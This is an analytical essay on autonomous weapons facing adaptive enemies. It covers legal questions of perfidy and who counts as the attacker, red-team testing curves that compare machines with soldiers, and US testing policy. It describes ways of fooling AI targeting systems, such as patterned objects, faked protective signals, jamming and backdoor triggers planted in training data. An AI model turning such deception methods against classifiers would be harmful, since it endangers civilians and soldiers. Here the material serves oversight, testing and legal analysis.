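Something like this may have happened in Latvia on 7 May 2026, when three Ukrainian drones crossed the border from Russia and one exploded at an oil storage site, damaging empty tanks. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russian electronic warfare had deliberately diverted them. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* raises the possibility that Russian jamming may instead have forced a drone to rely on its onboard AI, which mistook the Latvian terminal for a similar-looking Russian one. If so, a purely defensive measure caused an attack on a neutral country's oil depot that neither side wanted. Nobody has confirmed that explanation, or that the drone carried such software.

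### False protection

Kwik also describes tricks that prevent an attack by making an AI system falsely detect people whom the law protects. An enemy could make an AI surveillance system detect dozens of civilians around an arms depot, so that the army calls off its attack for fear of killing too many. The enemy could also give its soldiers sunglasses that make an autonomous tank classify them as staff of the International Committee of the Red Cross, so that they could walk up to the tank and destroy it.

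Neither trick directly harms a civilian. Kwik doubts that the imaginary crowd counts as using human shields, which the law forbids because it puts real people in danger. The sunglasses look more like perfidy, the crime of feigning protected status to betray an enemy's trust. But in 2024 he preferred the view that perfidy requires a human victim, since a machine only executes its programming and cannot be fooled. An enemy may also not know what it is feigning, because it can see that the sunglasses work but not which label they produce.

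Two years later, Kwik and two co-authors took a different position in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), published on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War. They imagine a convoy of unmanned carriers that transmits humanitarian identification codes, gets past an automated defence and then releases attack drones that kill people. They argue that this is perfidy if the designers meant to exploit the defence's compliance with the law, because the rule against perfidy protects the reliability of the signals, not anyone's feelings of trust.

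Faking protective signs can also endanger civilians. The better a weapon respects these signs, the more easily an enemy can exploit it by faking them. Armies exploited this way will be tempted to make their weapons ignore the signs, which would put real ambulances at risk. Articles of War's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) traces the ban on misusing such signs to the same fear, that unlimited deception would make "every entity a potential defector".

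Sparrow observed that soldiers react in the same way after a false surrender. With machines, though, both the trick and the reaction can spread faster. An enemy can copy a working signal across its whole fleet, and the other side can make all of its weapons ignore that signal with one update.

### Which side is the attacker

Under the law of war, the side that carries out an attack has the strictest duties, such as verifying targets and weighing expected civilian harm against the military gain. The First Additional Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. Handing out figurines is not violent, and the army whose guns fired did not know what was happening, so each side could deny that it was the attacker.

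Kwik proposes that a countermeasure is an attack if the people using it intend to cause death, injury or damage, or could reasonably foresee that it will. The enemy in the turtle story meant to kill civilians, so handing out the turtles was an unlawful attack, carried out through the other side's guns. Turning a weapon on its owner's troops is also an attack, so the enemy has to consider any civilians nearby. Wasting the weapon's ammunition or making it perform worse in general counts as an attack only if the harm was foreseeable, and hiding normally doesn't count.

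An attacker's ability to foresee where the errors will fall also depends on timing. Someone who triggers a backdoor in a crowded street knows much more about this than someone who corrupts training data months before an army uses the weapon, and who can seldom foresee it. The earlier attack also gives the army time to look for the fault.

This goes further than the Oslo Manual of 2020, a statement of the law by a group of experts. Under the manual, an enemy that merely foresees that its interference will make a weapon indiscriminate does not take on the attacker's duties, though it may breach lesser duties. William Boothby, a former senior legal officer in the Royal Air Force, also distinguishes taking control of a weapon from deflecting it. In *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (Articles of War, 2026), he writes that the firing side may remain the attacker after a deflection,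 and that many cases in between are hard to classify.

Maxime Nijs of Ghent University agrees with Kwik in *Jamming Enemy Weapon Systems and the Law of Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026). In his example, an army jams drones on their way to its headquarters, and one of them hits an apartment block. He argues that the jamming was an attack, because the army could expect some of the drones to crash and cause damage. In his view, the army directed the attack at the drones, not at civilians, but it still had to weigh the danger to people nearby and consider safer defences.

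The legal definition of "attack" leaves a gap where an enemy endangers its own people. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a set of worked legal problems from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, includes a state that hacks an incoming missile and steers it into one of its own neighbourhoods to accuse the other side of a war crime. *Scenario 27* concludes that this clearly violates the right to life but is not an "attack", because the state did not direct the violence against its adversary. By the same reasoning, an enemy that handed out turtles in a town it still held might escape the attacker's duties that Kwik wants to impose.

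The weapon's owner still has duties when responsibility shifts to the enemy. Kwik argues that the owner must keep checking that the weapon is reliable and step in when it becomes dangerous, as far as the interference is foreseeable and detectable. An owner who fields a badly corrupted system could be guilty of an indiscriminate attack. Nijs similarly argues that the owner must take feasible steps to protect its weapons against known forms of interference.

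### Whether provoked harm counts in the comparison

Lawyers ask who is responsible for the people killed on their way home from the market. Someone who compares weapons with soldiers also has to decide whether to include those deaths in the weapon's total.

One view is that deaths an enemy provokes do not count against the weapon. In Kwik's story, the enemy chose the victims and used the guns to kill them. Nijs similarly concludes that a side weighing expected civilian harm before an attack need not include harm from the other side's jamming, just as it need not include harm from debris when the other side shoots down a drone. Counting every provoked death against a weapon would also let an enemy get a good weapon withdrawn by killing enough people with it, as happens in the story.

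The other answer is that they do, because the comparative argument is about how many civilians die, not who is to blame. If soldiers had guarded the town, the people with turtles would be alive. An army that knows this and puts the same guns back may not be the legal attacker next time, but it has still chosen the option in which more people die. The worry about incentives also supports this answer, because the enemy gains nothing from turtles once they can't fool the guards.

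For deciding whether to send soldiers or the machine, the case for counting provoked harm seems stronger than the case against. Leaving it out makes sense for a court that has to assign guilt, but a defender of the machine who leaves it out is no longer basing the argument on the number of dead. That defender would also have to leave it out of the soldiers' record. Many wrongful killings by soldiers happen because fighters dress as civilians or travel in civilian cars. Suppose 40 of the soldiers' 45 wrongful attacks in the vehicle example happened because the enemy was moving troops in civilian trucks. Leaving those out would reduce the soldiers' count to 5, fewer than the machine's 9.

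## What kind of test could show superiority against an adapting enemy

If the comparison counts deaths that an enemy provokes, the figure for a weapon has to come from a test in which someone tries to provoke them. Such a test is expensive and awkward to run, so defenders may reasonably ask whether an improved fixed benchmark would do instead, or whether an ordinary one is good enough in some places or for a time.

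### Adding known tricks to the benchmark

The easiest improvement is to add tricks to the test set. Testers could include people under cardboard boxes, guns made of logs and trucks with patterned panels, and score both the machine and the soldiers on them. This would give a rough measure of how each copes with tricks. Testers could also catch an update that fixes one fault but brings back an old one.

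The trouble is that such a test goes stale. Suppose the machine errs on 5% of the tricks in the set, because its developers trained it on them, and on 70% of tricks it has never met. Suppose also that the enemy replaces a fifth of its tricks every month. After t months, a share of 0.8^t of the enemy's tricks are still ones that the testers included, so:

machine's error on tricks = 0.05 · 0.8^t + 0.70 · (1 − 0.8^t)

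That gives 5% at the start, 37% after three months and 53% after six. The benchmark score stays at 5% because neither the machine nor the test set has changed. These numbers are invented, but the Go program KataGo followed the same pattern when it lost to new variants of the ring attacks after training on known ones.

The choice of tricks can also bias the comparison. Tricks drawn from research papers would mostly target machines and so favor soldiers, while those drawn from an army's manuals on camouflage and deception would favor machines. Testers can't know the right mix in advance, because the enemy will choose it.

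### Mathematical guarantees

Some classifiers come with a proof that no change of a certain kind to the input can alter their output. Such a proof avoids the objection that no finite test can bound worst-case error, because it covers an unlimited number of cases. The best-known method that works on large networks is randomized smoothing. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 exactly how much protection it gives.

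The method builds a new classifier out of an ordinary one. It makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and has the ordinary classifier label them all. The new classifier returns the most common label. If an enemy alters the picture slightly, the cloud of noisy copies also shifts slightly, but it still overlaps almost completely with the old one. The vote counts therefore can't change much, and a label that won by a wide margin will win again.

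Let σ be the strength of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that get the winning label. Let Φ⁻¹ be the function that turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The answer cannot change as long as the alteration is smaller than:

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The size of an alteration here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every brightness value in the picture.

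Suppose brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white, σ is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies come back as "tank". Then R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64, and the guarantee covers only alterations smaller than that. Turning a single pixel from black to white changes three brightness values (red, green and blue) by 1 each, which is an alteration of size √3, or 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. If the enemy spreads the alteration evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the guarantee covers a change to each value of less than half a step on the usual 256-step brightness scale.

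The software also has to estimate p by sampling. With 100,000 noisy copies and a one in a thousand chance of a false guarantee, R cannot exceed about 1.9 at this noise level, even if every copy gets the same label. That covers one pixel changing from black to white, but not two. Stronger noise raises the limit but hides the tank, so the classifier makes more errors on ordinary pictures. Cohen and his colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 49% of ImageNet photographs against alterations smaller than 0.5. By 2022 Nicholas Carlini and others had raised that to 71%.

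Other guarantees cover a sticker of limited size, which is closer to what an enemy would use. In one version, the software labels many overlapping vertical strips of the picture separately and takes a vote. If the picture is 224 pixels wide and each strip is 19 pixels wide, a sticker 32 pixels wide can touch at most 50 strips (32 + 19 − 1). At worst, each of these strips switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two, so the answer stays the same if the lead is more than 100 votes. But netting over a whole tank touches every strip that shows the tank.

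These guarantees also show only that the classifier's answer stays the same, not that it is right. If it labels a bus as a tank, the proof shows only that it will also label slightly altered pictures of the bus as a tank. The guarantees don't cover an inflatable missile launcher, because it is not a slightly altered version of anything in the test set. A guarantee that covered everything the enemy could do could settle the comparison, but nobody knows how to define mathematically everything people can build from plywood, paint and canvas.

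### Places where an enemy controls little

An army could instead keep the benchmark as it is and use the weapon only where an enemy has little influence on what it sees. How little is enough follows from the formula for average error. Make the most pessimistic assumption for the machine, that it fails on every trick and the soldiers fail on none. If the machine's lead on ordinary cases is d, and tricks make up a share q of all cases, the two are level when:

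q = d / (1 + d)

In the earlier invented example, the machine erred on 3% of ordinary cases and the soldiers on 10%, so d is 0.07 and q is about 6.5%. If an army could be sure that tricks would never make up more than 6.5% of the cases the weapon meets, the fixed benchmark would be enough, and the army would not need to know anything else about the tricks.

It is unclear whether any real setting has such a limit. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, American law professors who have argued against a ban, point to missile defence and undersea warfare as suitable uses because few civilians are nearby. But an enemy may still control most of what the weapon detects there. In missile defence, the enemy builds nearly all the intended targets and chooses their paths, speeds and decoys. A submarine's crew can run it quietly or launch decoys that imitate its sound.

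Removing bystanders can make the problem worse, because it raises the share of encounters that are tricks. Most of what a weapon meets on a busy road has nothing to do with the enemy, but at a fence that civilians avoid, nearly everyone who approaches is an enemy, and nearly every approach may be a trick.

Physics does limit the enemy in some of these settings. A missile must fly towards a ship at high speed to hit it, and a gun like the Phalanx can look for that motion. The enemy can add decoys, but paint won't hide the motion, so a real attack is hard to conceal. False alarms can still happen, even without enemy deception. In 2003, during the war with Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

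The case for autonomous weapons in these settings is therefore mostly that their errors harm few civilians and that soldiers can't do the job fast enough by hand. Both are good arguments, but neither requires machines to beat soldiers on a benchmark.

The Department of Defense also treats such weapons differently. It exempts weapons from senior review if operators supervise them, they defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and they select only equipment as targets. In 2023 it extended the exemption to weapons that protect drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Exempt weapons still have to pass the ordinary tests.

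### Until the enemy learns

An enemy has the least influence on a weapon's performance before it knows the weapon exists. An army could therefore accept a benchmark result for the first weeks of use, then retest the weapon or withdraw it. But in Ukraine the time before the enemy adapts has ranged from weeks to months, so it would be hard to set the date for retesting or withdrawal in advance.

The army could monitor the weapon's error rate instead of relying on a fixed schedule. Suppose a weapon errs in 3% of engagements, and the army checks them in batches of 20 and withdraws the weapon if a batch contains three or more errors. While the true rate stays at 3%, each batch has about a 2% chance of causing a needless withdrawal. If an enemy trick raises the rate to 30%, each batch has a 96% chance of triggering a withdrawal. The army will therefore probably notice within about 20 engagements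 if it can check them all. If it can reconstruct only one in ten, because the drones destroy their own evidence, it will take about 200.

An enemy can also defeat monitoring over time by saving a trick until it matters. During the Second World War, Britain and Germany both discovered that strips of foil dropped from aircraft would swamp the other side's radar, and both held back for fear that the other would copy the idea. Britain first used the strips over Hamburg on the night of 24 July 1943. It lost 12 of 791 bombers, about 1.5%, compared with about 6% on earlier raids on the city. Even if the Germans had monitored their radar carefully until then, they would have seen no decline.

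### Attacking the weapon and the soldiers

Testers can find out how fast a weapon's performance falls under attack by hiring a team to play the enemy. They would state beforehand what access, time and money the team has. Access could mean watching the weapon from a distance, owning a working copy or having the software itself. The team would use only materials that a real enemy could obtain and set up in front of a moving sensor.

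The team would attack the weapon and, separately, soldiers with the same mission in the same terrain. Actors would play the civilians, nobody would use live ammunition, and referees who know which vehicles are military would count the errors. The referees would also require the weapon and the soldiers to each attack at least, say, 80% of the military vehicles, because a weapon that never fired would otherwise win.

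The attacking team should look for the tricks that work best against each opponent. It would need fresh soldiers for most attempts, so an hour spent attacking soldiers will often achieve less than an hour spent attacking a machine, as it would for a real enemy.

The referees also have to guard against luck. Suppose the team tries 50 useless tricks, 20 times each, on soldiers who err 10% of the time anyway. There is an 89% chance that at least one trick will seem to cause errors in a quarter or more of its trials. The referees should therefore repeat the most successful trick in new trials and record only the second result. The attackers should not work for the office that is buying the weapon, and should earn more when they succeed. When the Army scored Patriot after the 1991 war, most of the scorers had an incentive to rate the weapon as successful.

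The result is a curve showing the error rate that the team can cause after a given amount of effort. The figures below are invented, and the error rate is wrongful attacks as a share of the civilian vehicles that each side meets.

| Hours of attack | Machine | Soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 12% |
| 30 | 9% | 14% |
| 100 | 16% | 16% |
| 200 | 40% | 18% |
| 200, after a software update and a briefing | 4% | 11% |
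| 300 | 15% | 16% |

A fixed benchmark would show only the machine's lead at the start. After 100 hours of attack, the machine has lost that lead. By 200 hours, the attacking team has found a pattern that makes the machine attack two in five civilian vehicles, while the soldiers have become only a little worse. The developers then retrain the machine on the recordings, the soldiers hear about the tricks that fooled them, and the machine leads again. A test at 200 hours would be as misleading as one at the start if nobody tested again after the update.

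Whether the machine is better overall depends on how quickly the updates come. If errors rise linearly between the rows of the table, the machine's error rate averages about 19% over the first 200 hours and the soldiers' about 16%. Over the first 100 hours, the machine averages about 11% and the soldiers about 14%. If the same pattern repeated after every update, the machine would do better overall as long as each update came after no more than about 158 hours of attack.

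How many days 158 hours of work takes depends on the enemy. One team working ten hours a day would need 16 days. Ten such teams could finish in under two if they did not duplicate each other's work. An army whose updates take three months, as the JDAM's improved version did, would fall far behind either enemy.

### What the attackers' hours can prove

Such a test can refute the claim that a weapon beats soldiers. Once the team can repeatedly make the machine attack 40% of civilian vehicles, a good score on ordinary cases no longer supports that claim, at least for that version of the machine against an enemy with similar access. A defender of the machine can fairly object that the soldiers' 18% is only the worst error rate this team managed to cause, and that a better team might have caused a higher one. The testers can answer by giving the team much more time with the soldiers. If the soldiers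 still err less than the machine after ten times the effort, the objection becomes hard to maintain.

A good result for the machine proves less. Suppose the team works for 500 hours and never finds a trick that puts the machine behind the soldiers. If teams of this skill find such tricks at a steady average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in 500 hours is e^(−500λ). This is 5% when λ is about 0.006, or one trick every 167 hours. So the testers can be 95% confident only that a similar team would need more than about 167 hours on average to find one. Ten enemy teams could together work 167 hours in two or three days.

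The same formula gives the amount of testing needed for stronger evidence. Suppose the army expects the enemy to spend 10,000 hours, and wants 95% confidence that the enemy is more likely to fail than to succeed. The enemy has an even chance of success when λ is ln 2 / 10,000. To rule out any higher rate, the testers need ln 20 / λ hours without a success, which is about 43,000 hours, more than four times what the enemy is expected to spend.

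Testers need fewer hours of attack if they give the attackers better access than the enemy is likely to have. If a team with the complete software fails for 500 hours, an equally skilled team that can only watch the weapon should not do better. Testers can't give attackers the same access to a soldier, since nobody has a copy of a soldier's brain. All of these calculations assume that attackers find weaknesses at a steady rate and that the testers' team is as inventive as the enemy. New search software or one clever recruit could let the enemy find weaknesses much faster than the testers did.

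A weapon meets this standard if its curve stays below the soldiers' curve for as much effort as the enemy can make between updates. It doesn't have to withstand unlimited effort, which soldiers can't do either. An army could roughly estimate both curves and that amount of effort.

### What the Pentagon requires

No government seems to have published such a test, but the United States has required something like it for over a decade. In 2012, in the first version of its directive, the Department of Defense wrote that testing "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". In 2023 it weakened "will ensure" to providing "sufficient confidence", and limited the adversaries to those using "realistic and practicable countermeasures".

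Pentagon official Michael Horowitz described the 2023 changes to the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He said the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also judged that the update clarified the policy without changing much of its substance.

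The softer wording is arguably more accurate, because no test can ensure how a weapon will perform against every adaptive adversary. The 2023 text still uses the stronger verb in its chapter on testing, which aims "to ensure" that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. But the department does not specify how much confidence is sufficient or how hard the people playing the adversary should try, so a tester could meet the requirement with either an afternoon of jamming or 40,000 hours of attack.

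Applying the phrase "realistic and practicable" also requires somebody to decide before the war what is practicable, and few engineers would have included somersaulting for 300 metres.

Other parts of the 2023 directive resemble the later rows of the invented table. Testers must confirm that developers can quickly reprogram a weapon's software using new data. Before the weapon is fielded, senior officials must verify that developers can do this fast enough to correct unexpected behaviour, and that somebody will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and input data. The 2012 version contained neither requirement.

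The directive is weaker on testing after an update. It requires tests, automated where possible, to show that the change has not degraded "critical safety features". These checks are sensible, but they measure the new version against a list of old requirements, which is again a fixed benchmark. The directive also calls for testing that AI is robust "according to design requirements", so the test depends heavily on how those requirements were written. It does not require testing whether soldiers would do the job better.

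### The rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

The memorandum also calls for AI systems that are reliable and robust, but it defines those words without mentioning an enemy. Reliability is performance without failure "under given conditions", and robustness is the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances", including unintended ones. A weapon that coped with snow and new camera angles could meet both definitions and still fail against a determined opponent. Adversarial attacks appear only in the definition of incident response, which covers what to do after a system has gone wrong.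 The memorandum separately ordered, within 120 days, standard methods for testing national security AI. Those methods may fill this gap, but officials can keep them classified.

The memorandum also encourages agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI, which could make the attackers' work easier. If a weapon uses an open-source model, testers should give that model to their attacking team, since the enemy will have it too.

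A week after the memorandum, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the rewrite "compresses" testing (Gallego, 2026). He worried that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons into killing American troops or local civilians, which could lead host countries to close their bases and airspace to the United States. He asked whether the department had assessed this risk and requested an answer by 26 June. Kwik's story of the turtle figurines illustrates the same danger.

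No new version of the directive seems to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, though the Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* points out that the Pentagon has long disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review. Outsiders therefore can't judge how hard anyone has attacked a weapon before approving it.

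The Pentagon is planning a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The near-term deadlines concern the command's leader, staff and legal powers. The command's mission includes making adaptation a routine part of operations, which could shorten the time between updates.

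Congress may put the testing rule into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against "adaptive adversaries". This is close to the 2012 wording and omits the later phrase about practicable countermeasures. The bill would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which would help developers notice enemy tricks sooner. The House committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the summer, it was unclear whether the Senate's rules would survive.

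### Who would run the test

The operational test office, which the Senate committee wants to give this job, has lost much of its capacity. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous size. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. Attacking every new weapon for thousands of hours, and attacking soldiers for comparison, would take many skilled people. The office could hire contractors to do the attacking, but it would still need its own experts to judge whether they had tried hard enough.

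DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), announced in 2019, paid researchers to develop defences against altered inputs and ways to measure how well those defences work. One product was Armory, free software that runs many attacks against many defences under the same conditions. This makes defences easier to compare, but a defence can pass a standard set of automated attacks and still fail against somebody who studies it, as Tramèr and colleagues found.

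The agency's newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is closer to what the comparison needs. Launched in 2025, it aims to build a "red team", a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI-enabled military systems. The team is supposed to combine physical tricks, electronic warfare, cyber attacks and altered inputs, as a real enemy might. If the programme recorded how many hours each successful attack took, it could draw the machine's curve. To draw the soldiers' curve, it would also have to attack soldiers doing the same job, which is not part of SABER's stated aim.

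### Legal reviews

Lawyers also examine weapons before armies use them. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts similar reviews under its own rules. The 2023 directive requires a legal review before the department develops an autonomous weapon, another before it fields the weapon, and another when it modifies a weapon.

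The directive requires these reviewers to check consistency with domestic and international law, especially the law of war, but does not require them to ask about countermeasures. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews includes the accuracy and reliability of a weapon's targeting mechanism among the factors to consider, but sets no standard for how the mechanism should perform once an enemy interferes with it.

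Reviewers traditionally consider a weapon's normal or expected use, and need not foresee every way a soldier might misuse it. If an enemy can be expected to try a trick, facing that trick is part of the weapon's expected use, and a reviewer should not dismiss it as misuse. An army whose sentry gun shoots shoppers because somebody gave them turtles patterned to fool it is still using the gun as intended. The law prohibits weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military target, so a reviewer should want to know how much effort an enemy needs to make a weapon that unreliable. Finding out requires a curve of error against enemy effort rather than an error rate from a test range with no enemy.

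Frequent updates make legal review difficult. In the invented test, the machine stayed ahead only because its developers changed it quickly, but each change produces a weapon slightly different from the one the lawyers approved. A full review every two weeks would be impractical, and a single review of all future versions would mean approving software that doesn't exist yet. The lawyers could instead approve the weapon along with conditions for keeping it in use, such as a maximum number of days between attacks by the testers' team and an error rate at which the army must withdraw it.
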